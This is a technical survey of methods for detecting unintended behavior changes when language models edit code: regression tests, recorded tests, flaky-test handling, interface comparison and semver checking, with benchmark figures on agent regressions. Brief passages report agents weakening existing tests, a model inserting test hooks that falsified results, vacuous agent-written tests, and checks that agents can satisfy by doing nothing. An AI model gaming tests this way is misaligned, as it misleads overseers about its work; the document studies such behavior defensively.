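# Detecting unintended behavior changes outside the requested edit in generated code

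## What counts as an unintended behavior change

A large language model asked to edit a program may carry out the instruction but also change how the program behaves elsewhere. For example, the new version may reject an input that the old version accepted, or write to a file that the old version did not change. Programmers have always made this mistake when maintaining software, and many of the methods for catching it are older than language models. These methods matter more now that coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and revise a project over many steps, sometimes make changes that nobody reads line by line.

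In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often agents break working code. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. Ten agents worked through the chains, each building on its own code from the previous step, and hidden tests ran after every request. In 22.9% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts at a chain, at least one test that had passed later failed. This was the lowest rate of the ten agents, and Kimi K3 had the highest, at 42.8%. These rates cover 20 requests, so the rate for a single edit is lower, and they include only failures that the hidden tests detect.

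The detection task is to determine, from the old code, the instruction and the new code, whether anything changed that should not have. The *requested edit* is the behavior change requested in the instruction, including its necessary effects on other code. An *unintended behavior change* is a difference in what the program does after the edit that was neither requested nor implied in the instruction.

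Instructions almost never state what should stay the same. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, in *"And nothing else"*, found the same problem in formal specifications. These state what must hold before and after a procedure runs, but it is hard to express in them that the procedure changes nothing else. The paper relates this to the frame problem, the older puzzle of how to describe everything that an action leaves unchanged.

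### A small example

The following Python module reads prices, adds them up and prints a total.

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.strip().lstrip("$"))

def total(prices, discount=0):
    return sum(prices) * (1 - discount)

def invoice(lines, discount=0):
    prices = [parse_price(line) for line in lines]
    return f"Total: {total(prices, discount)}"
```

The instruction is "Round total to two decimals." A one-line replacement is enough. Patch A makes that replacement and adds a special case to `parse_price`:

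```python
def parse_price(text):
    if text == "":
        return 0.0
    return float(text.strip().lstrip("$"))

def total(prices, discount=0):
    return round(sum(prices) * (1 - discount), 2)
```

Patch B rounds the total in the same way, spreads `parse_price` over several lines and renames a variable in `invoice`:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    cleaned = text.strip()
    while cleaned.startswith("$"):
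        cleaned = cleaned[1:]
    amount = float(cleaned)
    return amount

def total(prices, discount=0):
    return round(sum(prices) * (1 - discount), 2)

def invoice(lines, discount=0):
    amounts = [parse_price(line) for line in lines]
    return f"Total: {total(amounts, discount)}"
```

The existing tests cover only ordinary prices. They check that `parse_price("$4.50")` gives 4.5, that `total([1.5, 2.25])` gives 3.75, and that `invoice(["$4.50", "3.25"])` gives "Total: 7.75". Both patches pass all of these tests, but they behave differently from each other on a few other calls.

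| Call | Old code | Patch A | Patch B | Status of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total([10.5, 0.25], 0.25)` | 8.0625 | 8.06 | 8.06 | requested |
| `invoice(["$10.50", "$0.25"], 0.25)` | Total: 8.0625 | Total: 8.06 | Total: 8.06 | implied by the request |
| `parse_price("")` | ValueError | 0.0 | ValueError | unintended in Patch A |
| `invoice(["$5.00", ""])` | ValueError | Total: 5.0 | ValueError | unintended in Patch A |

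With Patch A, an item whose price is missing no longer stops the invoice. The customer gets it free.

Patch B has the larger diff, adding eight lines and removing four, while Patch A adds three and removes one. *Over-editing* is changing more code than the request needs, whether or not behavior changes. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured it in repairs that pass their tests. Both patches over-edit, but only Patch A changes behavior outside the request.

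### The target, its callers and the rest

In the example, the request targets `total`. Its result should change wherever the discounted sum has more than two decimals. Everything else about it should stay the same. It should still accept a discount, return 3.75 for the prices in the test, and raise an error for a list of strings.

The instruction does not mention `invoice`, but the text that `invoice` returns has to change because it includes the result of `total`. A check that required `invoice` to behave exactly as before would reject every correct patch. `parse_price`, however, should behave as before, because it does not call `total` or use its result, and rounding a sum has no bearing on how a program should read a price.

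The last row of the table shows that a single function can fall under more than one of these descriptions. The change in `invoice` is a necessary consequence of the request for lines with ordinary prices, but it is unintended for a list with an empty line, where it comes from `parse_price`. We therefore have to classify changes input by input. It helps to ask whether a correct edit could have left the behavior for that input as it was. A correct edit had to change the invoice that used to read 8.0625, but it could have left the behavior for the empty line alone.

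*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a similar rule for edits to the text of the code. Its labelling scheme does not count an edit outside the target as extra if the new target code mechanically requires it, such as an import the function uses, a helper it calls or a type definition it references. By that rule, the special case in Patch A and the rewriting in Patch B are both extra. However, the rule does not determine whether any of the extra code matters to someone running the program.

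Callers can also depend on behavior that a diff changes in a seemingly harmless way. In *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a changed default argument. The developer may intend the new default for new calls, but existing calls that relied on the old value silently change behavior. They list several similar edits, many of which cause no crash, including removing a parameter, changing which exceptions a function raises, and making a Python function accept unknown keyword arguments without an error.

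### Why line numbers do not settle it

An edit can change the behavior of lines it does not touch, and it can change lines without affecting behavior, so "outside the requested edit" cannot mean the lines that the model should not have touched. *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program* (Horwitz, 1990) shows this with a short program that sets x to 0, sets it to 1 if some condition holds, copies x into y and outputs y. If a programmer replaces the 1 with a 2, a text comparison reports one changed line, but the copy and the output can now produce different values too. If the programmer instead renames x throughout, the comparison reports three changed lines, although no value differs.

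Flagging everything downstream of an edit would also flag behavior that has not changed. Horwitz also moves the assignment of 0 into an "else" branch. That assignment now runs less often, but y still receives the same value in every case, so a tool that followed the data from the moved line would wrongly flag the output. Similar errors arise between procedures. In the example from *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (2016), a new value for a delimiter variable changes what a second, unedited procedure does, but standard dataflow analysis also marks statements that the edit does not affect. No algorithm can find the exact set of semantically changed components for every program, so Horwitz's method computes a set that is safe but possibly too large.

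A small edit can change behavior well beyond the lines it touches. A developer of the Java project XWiki added one comparison to an `equals` method, and Danglot, Monperrus and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Approach and Benchmark to Detect Behavioral Changes of Commits* that the addition affects every method that relies on `equals`. Much over-editing, however, cannot affect the running program. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) sorts the extra edits that 18 models made on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Of these edits, 61% were to test files, 13% to documentation, 5% to comments or formatting, and 21% to code. The mix depends on the tasks, and on another benchmark, DeepSWE, code makes up 58%.

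A patch can cause an unintended change even when every edited line relates to the request. Fu and colleagues describe a patch to yt-dlp, a video downloader, that was supposed to handle invalid links to Vimeo videos in Patreon posts. The patch added a step that checks each link before downloading. But by then the code had already packed the link into a special form that the general-purpose request function could not handle, so the check also failed for valid links, and downloads that used to work stopped working.

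### What a check observes

Danglot and colleagues count an edit as a behavioral change if someone could write a test that passes on one version of the code and fails on the other. One such test is enough to prove a change, but failing to find one proves very little, because the right input may not have been tried. The definition also depends on what the test can check.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues count as an observation anything measurable that matters to the test's purpose, including output values, database state, execution time and power consumption. For a Python function, the usual candidates are the return value, any exception, changes to the arguments, printed output, files and timing.

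The choice determines whether a check reports each patch. A check that records return values and skips any call that raises an exception in either version will never report Patch A, whose only unintended change replaces an exception with a number. A check that records the type of each exception will report Patch A when it tries an empty string. If the check also compares the full error trace as text, it will raise a false alarm on Patch B, because Python's traces contain line numbers and source lines and Patch B has moved the failing call. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) compares console output and stack traces but avoids that false alarm by discarding cases in which both versions fail.

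Changes to a function's arguments are easy to overlook. A version of `total` that sorted `prices` in place could return the same rounded number but leave the caller's list in a different order. Timing can also change, even in a patch that looks harmless. The loop in Patch B copies the string once for each leading dollar sign, so a string with a hundred thousand of them would take noticeably longer than in the original. Few people would count that as a behavior change in a price parser, though they might in a program with strict deadlines. For a small library like this one, a reasonable default is to compare return values, exception types, changes to arguments and deliberate output, and to leave timing out unless someone depends on it.

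Some differences come from the measurement. *Treating Run-time Execution History as a First-Class Citizen* (2026) proposes storing a program's run-time behavior alongside each version of its code, and warns that differences between two stored records may reflect a changed environment or the way the tool records values. When the code and the observations have changed but the tests have not, it labels the result a candidate regression or an intended change. Observation alone cannot distinguish between the two.

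### The oracle problem

Deciding between those two labels takes an *oracle*, something that decides whether an observed output is right. Barr and colleagues define it as a partial function that takes what a tester did and saw and returns true or false, though it may return nothing for some cases. Good oracles are scarce because few projects have a full specification. But someone checking an edit has the old version of the program, which will produce an expected output for any input with no extra work.

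That output is useful only where behavior should stay the same. On `total([10.5, 0.25], 0.25)` the old code returns 8.0625, and a check that treated this as correct would fail both patches for doing what the instruction said. A patch that changed nothing would get a perfect score. Barr and colleagues write the oracle for a program whose requirements have changed as a combination of two, which in slightly simplified notation is:

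```text
D_new(x) = ΔD(x)     if the changed requirements cover x
           D_old(x)  otherwise
```

Here D_old is the old oracle, ΔD is the oracle for the new requirements, and x is the case under test. In the example, ΔD covers `total` when the discounted sum has more than two decimal places, and the invoices that print such sums. D_old covers the rest, including everything about `parse_price`. Finding where ΔD applies is difficult because the instruction is five words long and a program has many inputs.

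The old version can also be wrong. Tests that record a program's current behavior detect later changes, but, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes, they cannot reveal faults that were already there. The old `parse_price` accepts "$$5" and returns 5.0, which may well be a bug, and an oracle built from the old code will count any fix as an error. This is a reason to distinguish unintended behavior changes from regressions, although Fu and colleagues treat the two terms as one. A *regression* is behavior that was correct before an edit and is wrong after it. An unintended behavior change need not be a regression, because it can fix an old fault by accident.

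People may disagree about which of the two they are looking at. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) observes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, and uses a partial oracle that specifies only whether a given test should pass on a given version. One team might want a blank price to count as zero, but Patch A's change would still be unintended because nobody asked for it. That is easier to judge than whether the change is wrong.

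Tests written by developers are also oracles, but only for the few inputs they contain. A *fail-to-pass test* fails before the edit and should pass after it, so it checks the requested edit. A *pass-to-pass test* passes before the edit and should still pass after it, so it checks preservation. *StatePortal* (2026) explains that these labels describe a test relative to a particular pair of versions and are assigned by running the test on both. In the example, a new test that expects 8.06 from `total([10.5, 0.25], 0.25)` is fail-to-pass, and the three existing tests are pass-to-pass. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording separately who proposes a test's input, who determines the expected output and what validates that expectation. A developer who writes a test by hand usually does all three. When the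 old program is the oracle, a machine can propose the inputs and the old code can supply the outputs, but someone still has to decide which inputs should keep their old outputs.

### Four checks, diff size and rewards

Running the existing tests before and after the edit shows whether any pass-to-pass test has broken. Interface comparison checks for changes in the *API surface*, the names, signatures and types that other code can use. *Differential testing* runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their behavior. Equivalence checking is an attempt to prove *semantic equivalence*, meaning that two programs have the same observable behavior, under a stated definition of "observable", on every input in a stated domain. *Diff size* measures only how much text an edit changes, in lines, characters or tokens. It is often computed as an *edit distance* (Levenshtein distance), the smallest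 number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

Any of these can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program assigns each a number called the *reward*, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If Patch A and Patch B appear in the same group and the reward is the share of existing tests passed, both get the maximum reward and training favors neither.

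## Running the existing tests before and after the edit

A project's test suite is usually the easiest check for unintended behavior changes, because someone has already chosen the inputs and written down the expected results. It needs to run on both the old code and the edited code, because a test that fails after the edit may have failed before it too.

### The procedure

1. Run the full suite on the unedited code several times, with fixed dependencies and fixed random seeds.
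2. Discard every test whose result varies between those runs.
3. Label the rest pass-to-pass or fail-to-pass. Often no fail-to-pass test exists yet, so someone has to write one and confirm that it fails on the old code. Set aside any passing test whose result the request requires to change, and any failing test that a correct edit would not fix.
4. Apply the edit, then restore the original test files in case the edit changed them.
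5. Run the same tests on the edited code.
6. List every pass-to-pass test that no longer passes.

Suppose a function `run_suite` returns a dictionary of test names and outcomes. The comparison then takes a few lines of Python:

```python
runs = [run_suite(old_code) for _ in range(5)]
names = set().union(*runs)
stable = {t for t in names if len({run.get(t) for run in runs}) == 1}
pass_to_pass = {t for t in stable if runs[0][t] == "passed"} - superseded

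after = run_suite(new_code)
broken = {t for t in pass_to_pass if after.get(t) != "passed"}
```

The set `superseded` holds the tests that the request makes obsolete, such as one expecting `total([10.5, 0.25], 0.25)` to give 8.0625. Benchmarks have a human-written patch for each task, so they can automatically drop any test that the patch breaks. Someone checking a new request has no such patch and must read the tests to decide which are obsolete. Obsolete tests accumulate quickly in a live project. Cuadron and Gupta built chains of 20 requests from project histories. By the end of the chains, the developers' own later changes had overridden 24.5% of the tests for earlier requests.

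The last line of the code counts a test as broken unless it passes outright, so the list also includes tests that the edit deletes, renames or skips. Cuadron and Gupta use the same rule, and they restore the test files from frozen copies before every run, which prevents an agent from hiding a broken test by editing it. Restoring the files takes almost no effort, though such edits seem to be rare. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) had two language models look for existing tests that agents had weakened, and the rate was at most 1.8% of the judged runs for any agent.

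The software environment also needs protection. While building their benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta had a language model repair environments that failed to build. An audit found tricks such as test hooks that reported a pass on the old code as a failure, which made ordinary tests look like fail-to-pass tests. They dropped all 32 flagged environments and moved the grading to a separate container that the code under test could not reach.

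A broken pass-to-pass test is a reason to investigate, but sometimes the test itself is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WideSWE*, reviewed the tests for 120 tasks and found some that required a particular private helper name, a file at a fixed path or the exact text of an error message. One test for the TensorDict library checked both that a bad argument raised a `TypeError` and that the message contained certain words. They kept the check on the exception type and removed the check on the wording.

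### Flaky tests

A *flaky test* passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody has changed the code. Common causes are timing, network access, random numbers and tests that depend on the order in which they run. Even very rare failures add up over a large suite. If each of 1,000 tests fails spuriously 0.05% of the time, independently of the others, then

```text
P(at least one spurious failure) = 1 - (1 - 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.39
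```

About 39% of harmless edits would therefore appear to break something.

The repeated runs in step 1 do little about this. Over five runs, a test with a 0.05% failure rate has about a 0.25% chance of failing at all, so the first two steps would remove only two or three of the 1,000 tests. Repeated runs work better on badly flaky tests. A test that fails 20% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five runs and an 89% chance in ten.

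For rare failures, it is better to rerun the tests that fail after the edit. A given test has a 0.0005 squared chance of failing spuriously twice in a row, so with 1,000 tests, about one harmless edit in 4,000 would have a test that fails both times. This again assumes that failures are independent. If a server that the tests rely on is down for an hour, the second run will fail too, so it helps to run the failing tests on the old code at the same time.

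Rerunning a failed test can also hide a real problem. An edit may introduce a race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. If a test now fails on half of its runs, a single run detects the problem half the time, but requiring two failures in a row detects it only a quarter of the time. When the edit touches concurrent code, it is safer to run the suspect test perhaps 20 times on each version and compare the failure rates.

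Running the whole procedure on an edit that changes nothing is also useful, because any change it reports is a false alarm. The false alarm rate is a baseline for judging how often the procedure reports changes on real edits.

### Choosing tests when the suite is slow

Many suites are fast enough to run in full. Cuadron and Gupta report a median of 16 to 17 seconds to check one request, at an estimated cost of about a tenth of a cent, though many of their repositories are small. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) allow up to an hour for each test run in *SWE-CI*, and a run that long is too slow to repeat after every small edit.

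*Test selection* runs only the tests that the edit could affect. A tool first records which functions or files each test executes on the old code. After an edit, it runs the tests that executed any of the changed functions or files. If a patch changed only `parse_price`, the tool would run the test of `parse_price` and the test of `invoice`, which calls `parse_price`, and skip the test of `total`. Patch A also changes `total`, so all three tests would run.

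Test selection has to start from the diff. Choosing tests for the function named in the instruction would run the tests of `total` but skip the test of `parse_price`, where Patch A makes its unintended change.

Selection can miss tests when the records are incomplete. A record of executed Python functions does not show that a test depends on a configuration file. It also cannot include code that did not exist when the tool made the record, such as a new method that overrides an inherited one. A common compromise is to run the selected tests after each edit and the full suite before merging. Smaller runs also produce fewer false alarms. With 50 tests at the same 0.05% rate, about 2.5% of harmless edits would show a failure.

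### Scoring a whole suite

The procedure ends with a list of broken tests, but comparing many edits often calls for a single number. Chen and colleagues define one called the *normalized change*. Their benchmark starts an agent on an old version of a repository and asks it to work toward a later version over as many as 20 rounds. If n(c) is the number of tests that version c of the code passes, c0 is the starting version and c* is the target version, then

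```text
a(c) = (n(c) - n(c0)) / (n(c*) - n(c0))   if n(c) ≥ n(c0)
a(c) = (n(c) - n(c0)) / n(c0)             otherwise
```

The score runs from -1, when the agent has broken every test that passed at the start, to 1, when its code passes as many tests as the target. Suppose the starting version passes 40 tests and the target passes 50. An agent whose code passes 45 scores 5/10 = 0.5. An agent whose code passes 36 scores -4/40 = -0.1.

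The score depends only on the total number of passing tests, so new passes can cancel out broken tests. An agent that fixes five tests and breaks none scores 0.5, and so does one that fixes eight and breaks three. The formula also uses different scales above and below the starting number of passing tests. In this example, each test above that number adds 0.1, while each test below it subtracts only 0.025. The score is useful for tracking progress over a long project, but measuring preservation requires a separate count of broken tests.

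Chen and colleagues do this too, using a *zero-regression rate*, the share of tasks in which no passing test breaks at any point. The rate was below 25% for most of the 20 models they tested and above 50% for only two, both Claude Opus models. The tasks are long, with an average of 233 days and 71 commits between the starting and target versions, so these rates are weak evidence of the risk in a single edit.

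### How often agents break passing tests

Yan and Kjolstad report the clearest figures for single edits. They gave seven coding agents 199 tasks on Scorch, a compiler for tensor computations that extends PyTorch. All but five tasks are feature requests, and many require changes to code that existing features share. Scorch's own tests run operations on randomized inputs with fixed seeds and compare the results with a trusted reference, usually PyTorch. The table gives the share of applied patches that broke at least one of these tests, and the share of tasks in which every test passed, including those the agent wrote.

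| Model | Patches that broke an existing test | Tasks with every test passing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.6% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.2% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex but broke existing tests more often, so a model that completes more tasks does not necessarily cause fewer side effects. The agents' own tests did not reliably catch this breakage. In 19 of GPT-5.5's runs, all the tests the agent wrote passed even though an existing test broke.

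These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the task descriptions told the agents not to run the test suite. Some ran tests anyway, but an agent that normally runs the suite could find and fix many of these failures before finishing. All of the tasks also come from one unusually intricate codebase.

Yan and Kjolstad also found that failed patches were larger than successful ones for six of the seven agents. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the medians were 758 and 485 changed lines. This does not show that larger patches break more existing behavior. Depending on the agent, about 35% to 56% of failures broke no existing test, and harder tasks may need more code.

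In *WideSWE*, where each task requires changes to two or more repositories, agents preserved existing behavior better. Wang and colleagues report that, among repositories that needed a change and had pass-to-pass tests, the share in which all of those tests still passed ranged from 84.2% to 95.9% across seven combinations of model and agent software. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest share but completed the fewest tasks, at 10.8%. In about half of its failed runs, it identified the necessary work but never delivered it. An agent can keep existing tests passing by changing nothing, so a preservation rate means little without the completion rate.

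### Breaking earlier work by the same agent

Cuadron and Gupta also found that, for every model, regressions were the most common cause of the first failure in a chain of requests, with shares ranging from 37% to 55%. These percentages are rough because a language model assigned the causes, and in an earlier sample two such judges chose the same label only 55% of the time.

The count of which tests broke is more reliable because it comes from running them. Counting both first and later failures, 1,251 regressions broke a test that had been passing. In 1,111 of these (89%), the broken test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken a feature it had built itself. All the broken tests came from the original project in only 126 cases.

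In one example, GPT-5.6 was asked to make some decorators (Python functions that wrap other functions) stackable. It searched the project's history for earlier expectations about them and found that the latest commit had added them. It concluded that there was no established behavior to preserve and redesigned them. The agent had made that commit itself, in response to request 8, but had no memory of the work because each request started a new conversation. After the redesign, two of the tests for request 8 failed.

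The agents could run the original project's tests but never saw the hidden tests for earlier requests, which probably explains part of the imbalance. An agent that can run a suite will often fix the problems the suite catches, so anyone who reruns that suite on the finished patch will tend to miss the unintended changes that remain.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Ten agents built 73 features in 2 to 10 stages each, and they broke earlier behavior in only 3.3% of the features whose new behavior worked. This figure excludes every feature where the agent got the new behavior wrong, and agents that get it right may also be more careful with old behavior. The agents also kept one continuous session per feature, so they could remember what they had built, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to say how much memory contributed. Agents more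 often failed by carrying old mistakes forward than by breaking earlier behavior. Of the later stages that failed, 72.9% contained a defect from an earlier stage.

If nobody runs the tests before an agent edits the code, a defect that was already there can look like a regression. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own programs through 196 checkpoints and reruns all earlier tests at each one. GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% of checkpoints when only the tests for the current step counted, but 14.8% when the earlier tests counted too. Some of the difference comes from tests that stopped passing and some from tests that never passed. Cuadron and Gupta separate the two by running the same tests on the code before and after each request.

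### What a passing suite can miss

Patch A passes the invoice module's tests because none of them gives `parse_price` an empty string.

A coverage report, which lists the lines that the tests execute, would give a useful hint here. It would show that no test reaches the new line `return 0.0`. But the same behavior change also fits on a line that every call executes:

```python
def parse_price(text):
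    return float(text.strip().lstrip("$") or 0)
```

If stripping leaves nothing, the expression after `or` supplies a zero. The tests now execute every line of the function and still pass. Full coverage of the changed lines shows only that the tests ran them with some inputs, which may not include one that reveals a behavior change.

Tests can also execute a line without checking its result. In the audit by Yan and Kjolstad, 25.5% of the judged Qwen3-Coder runs contained at least one new test that would pass whatever the code did, for instance by calling a function and ignoring what it returned. Such a test raises coverage but detects almost nothing except a crash. Tests that do check results can still miss small changes. Scorch's tests, for example, allow numerical differences of up to about one part in a thousand, so they miss any change smaller than that.

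*Mutation testing* measures whether tests check results. A tool makes a small change to the code and reruns the tests. If none fails, the tests do not check whatever the change affected. In either patch, all three existing tests still pass when `round(..., 2)` is replaced with `round(..., 3)`, because they execute the rounding but do not check the number of decimals.

Benchmarks for code editing can have the same weakness. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) audited such benchmarks in *Edit, but verify* and found weak tests that overlook extraneous edits. If a task's tests call only the function named in the instruction, a model can rewrite the rest of the file and still get full marks. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence that the model can make the requested edit, but weak evidence that it changed nothing else. The same caution applies when pass-to-pass results are used as a training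 reward.

Ordinary project test suites also miss many behavior changes. In the evaluation of ChangeGuard, a tool that runs the old and new versions of a changed function, existing tests caught only 7.6% of the edits that changed behavior. Test suites can also miss refactorings that change behavior by mistake.

### Recording the old behavior in new tests

When the existing suite is thin, new tests can record what the old code does before anyone applies the edit. The method is simple. A generator proposes inputs for the functions that the edit might affect, the old code runs on them, and the observed results become the expected results. For `parse_price`, the recorded tests might look like this:

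```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("text, expected", [
    ("$4.50", 4.5), (" 3 ", 3.0), ("$$5", 5.0),
])
def test_recorded_values(text, expected):
    assert parse_price(text) == expected

@pytest.mark.parametrize("text", ["", "free", "4,50"])
def test_recorded_errors(text):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        parse_price(text)
```

Patch B passes all six cases, but Patch A fails the one with the empty string. After the same repeated runs on the old code to remove unstable results such as timestamps, the tests join the pass-to-pass set. Recorded tests for `total` need more care, because one that expects 8.0625 belongs in `superseded`.

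Language models are good at proposing such inputs but less reliable at predicting results. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, tested eight models on small Java and Python programs from a public collection. For each model, they kept 100 programs for which all of its generated tests passed. They then altered the programs and, in a new session, asked the model to write tests for the altered versions from scratch.

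Some alterations changed behavior, for example by shortening a loop by one step. The share of new tests that passed on the altered program fell from 100% to about 66%. Of the 23,977 tests that failed, more than 99% passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that session. One program counted the distinct strings in its input, and the alteration made it ignore the last one. Given ten distinct strings, the altered program printed 9, but GPT-5.2 wrote a test that expected 10.

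Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on patterns from their training data, which probably includes these public programs or similar ones. The models may instead have taken the altered line for a bug and written tests for what the program seemed meant to do. In either case, they did not derive the expected results from the code they were given.

Other alterations, such as adding an `else` branch that does nothing or renaming a variable, left behavior unchanged, but the pass rate still fell to 79%. If someone used these tests to check a harmless edit, about a fifth would raise a false alarm.

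The study did not carry tests over from the old version to the new one, so it does not measure how well recorded tests detect unintended changes. It does show that the order of steps matters, because tests that a model writes after reading the edited code may describe the old program, the new program or neither. If the model writes the tests for the old code and they all pass on it before the edit, a harmless edit can break them only if they are flaky or depend on internal details.

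Recorded tests still detect changes only in the behavior they exercise. On the original programs, the models' tests covered 79% of lines and 76% of branches on average, with about 13 tests per program. Even in these small, self-contained programs, about a quarter of the branches had no test, so an edit that changed behavior only in those branches would pass the tests.

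## Comparing the public interface before and after the edit

Comparing the public interfaces of the two versions requires no test inputs. A tool lists everything that each version makes available to other code and reports the differences, so it can find a deleted function even if no test calls it. However, it cannot detect a change in a function's behavior if the function's signature (its name, parameters and types) stays the same.

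### Extracting and classifying the differences

1. Extract the API surface of each version. For every function, class and constant that other code can reach, record the import path, visibility, parameters, default values and types.
2. Match the items in the two versions, usually by import path. A renamed function appears as one removal and one addition.
3. Classify each difference. It is *breaking* if code that worked with the old version could stop working with the new one, and *compatible* otherwise.

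For the functions in a Python module, the standard library does most of the first two steps:

```python
import inspect

def surface(module):
    return {
        name: inspect.signature(item)
        for name, item in vars(module).items()
        if inspect.isfunction(item) and not name.startswith("_")
    }

old, new = surface(old_module), surface(new_module)
removed = old.keys() - new.keys()
added = new.keys() - old.keys()
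changed = {n for n in old.keys() & new.keys() if old[n] != new[n]}
```

The third step needs rules. Take a function that applies a discount and rounds the result:

```python
def apply_discount(price, discount, digits=2):
    return round(price * (1 - discount), digits)
```

The call `apply_discount(10, 0.25)` returns 7.5. The table shows what five edits to the signature do to that call.

| Edit | New parameters | Result of the call | Classification |
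|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | none | error | breaking |
| Two parameters swapped | `discount, price, digits=2` | -2.25 | breaking |
| Default changed | `price, discount, digits=0` | 8.0 | depends on the rules |
| Required argument added | `price, discount, currency, digits=2` | TypeError | breaking |
| Optional argument added at the end | `price, discount, digits=2, currency="USD"` | 7.5 | compatible |

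The swap is dangerous because the call still runs and returns a negative price. The Python code above catches it by comparing parameter names. A tool that compares only the types in order would miss it, because both parameters are numbers.

Every old call is still valid after the default changes, so a tool that checks only whether old calls still run would classify the edit as compatible. But any call that leaves out `digits` may now return a different number, so a check for unintended behavior changes should report the new default. The new required argument can also go unnoticed, because a call that passed the number of digits as a third argument would still run, with that number as the currency.

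A breaking change may be intended. If the instruction was to add a currency argument, the difference is expected, and the agent may have updated every caller in the project. A new public function, though compatible, may be something nobody requested. Someone checking an edit should therefore read the full list of differences, including the compatible ones.

### Source, binary and behavioral compatibility

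A change is *source compatible* if code written for the old version still compiles with the new one. It is *binary compatible* if code compiled against the old version still runs without recompilation. It is *behaviorally compatible* if that code also gets the same results.

In Java, a change can preserve source compatibility but break binary compatibility, or the reverse. If a method's parameter changes from `int` to the larger type `long`, source code that passes an `int` still compiles because Java converts the value automatically. But callers compiled before the change still refer to the `int` version, which no longer exists, so their calls fail with a `NoSuchMethodError`. If a method instead gains a checked exception, compiled callers still run, but source code that does not handle the exception no longer compiles.

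Two open-source tools, japicmp and Revapi, check for differences in the public interface by comparing compiled Java archives. Both distinguish source from binary compatibility. Source compatibility is usually enough for an application that the team always rebuilds in full. Binary compatibility matters for libraries and plugins that users replace without recompiling the rest of the program.

### How cargo-semver-checks works

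Rust packages, called crates, use *semantic versioning*, in which only a new major version may break code that depends on the package. The tool cargo-semver-checks compares two versions of a crate and reports changes that would need a new major version. Maintainers mostly run it before a release, but it can also take a git revision as its baseline, so it can check a single edit.

The tool gets its data from rustdoc, Rust's documentation generator, which can describe a crate's items in JSON. As *Speeding up Rust semver-checking by over 2000x* (2023) explains, each rule, or *lint*, consists of a query over that data, the smallest version change that would permit the difference, and templates for the error message. In simplified Python, the query for removed functions looks like this:

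```python
new_paths = {f.import_path for f in new_crate.functions}
missing = [f for f in old_crate.functions if f.import_path not in new_paths]
```

Early versions of the tool searched the entire new crate for each old function. Later versions look up the function's import path in an index, which cut the check on a crate with about 240,000 items from over five hours to eight seconds. Even before this change, most crates took about a minute. The check is fast enough for a team to run on every edit.

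The number of lints in cargo-semver-checks grew from 30 at the end of 2022 to 242 at the end of 2025, according to *cargo semver checks 2025 year in review*. The Rust Project's plan for 2026, *Continue resolving cargo-semver-checks blockers for merging into cargo*, lists 245, and later releases have added a few more. The lints cover changes such as a removed struct field, a method that now needs permission to modify its object, and a function that callers can now use only in code marked unsafe.

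Some lints find changes that are hard to see in a diff. Rust's compiler infers from a type's private contents whether threads can safely share it, so an edit to a private field can remove that property from a public type. In July 2022, a fix to the standard library accidentally did this to several iterators. *protecting the rust stdlib from breakage* lists this among several accidental breaks that experienced authors and reviewers overlooked, and reports that cargo-semver-checks now runs on proposed changes to the standard library.

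At the end of 2025, 17 of the lints reported additions that break nothing, and version 0.47.0 added seven more, according to the release notes copied by NewReleases. These lints are off by default because a maintainer preparing a release seldom needs them. They are worth turning on when checking an agent's edit because they can reveal an unrequested public method.

### What a scan of published packages found

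In 2023, Nowak, Gruevski and three collaborators ran the tool on 14,389 minor and patch releases of the 1,000 most-downloaded Rust packages. Such releases should never break existing code. They verified 3,062 violations in 464 releases, or 3.22% of the releases checked, and 172 of the packages had at least one violation.

The most common violation was a missing method, with 791 cases. In another 382 cases, a developer had added a variant to an *enum*, a type with a fixed list of possible values. This breaks callers because Rust code that handles each value separately must cover the whole list:

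```rust
match value {
    Example::First => {}
    Example::Second => {}
}
```

If the new version adds `Example::Third`, this code no longer compiles. Nowak and Gruevski call such snippets *witnesses*, and they counted a violation only if they had a witness that compiled with the old version but not with the new one.

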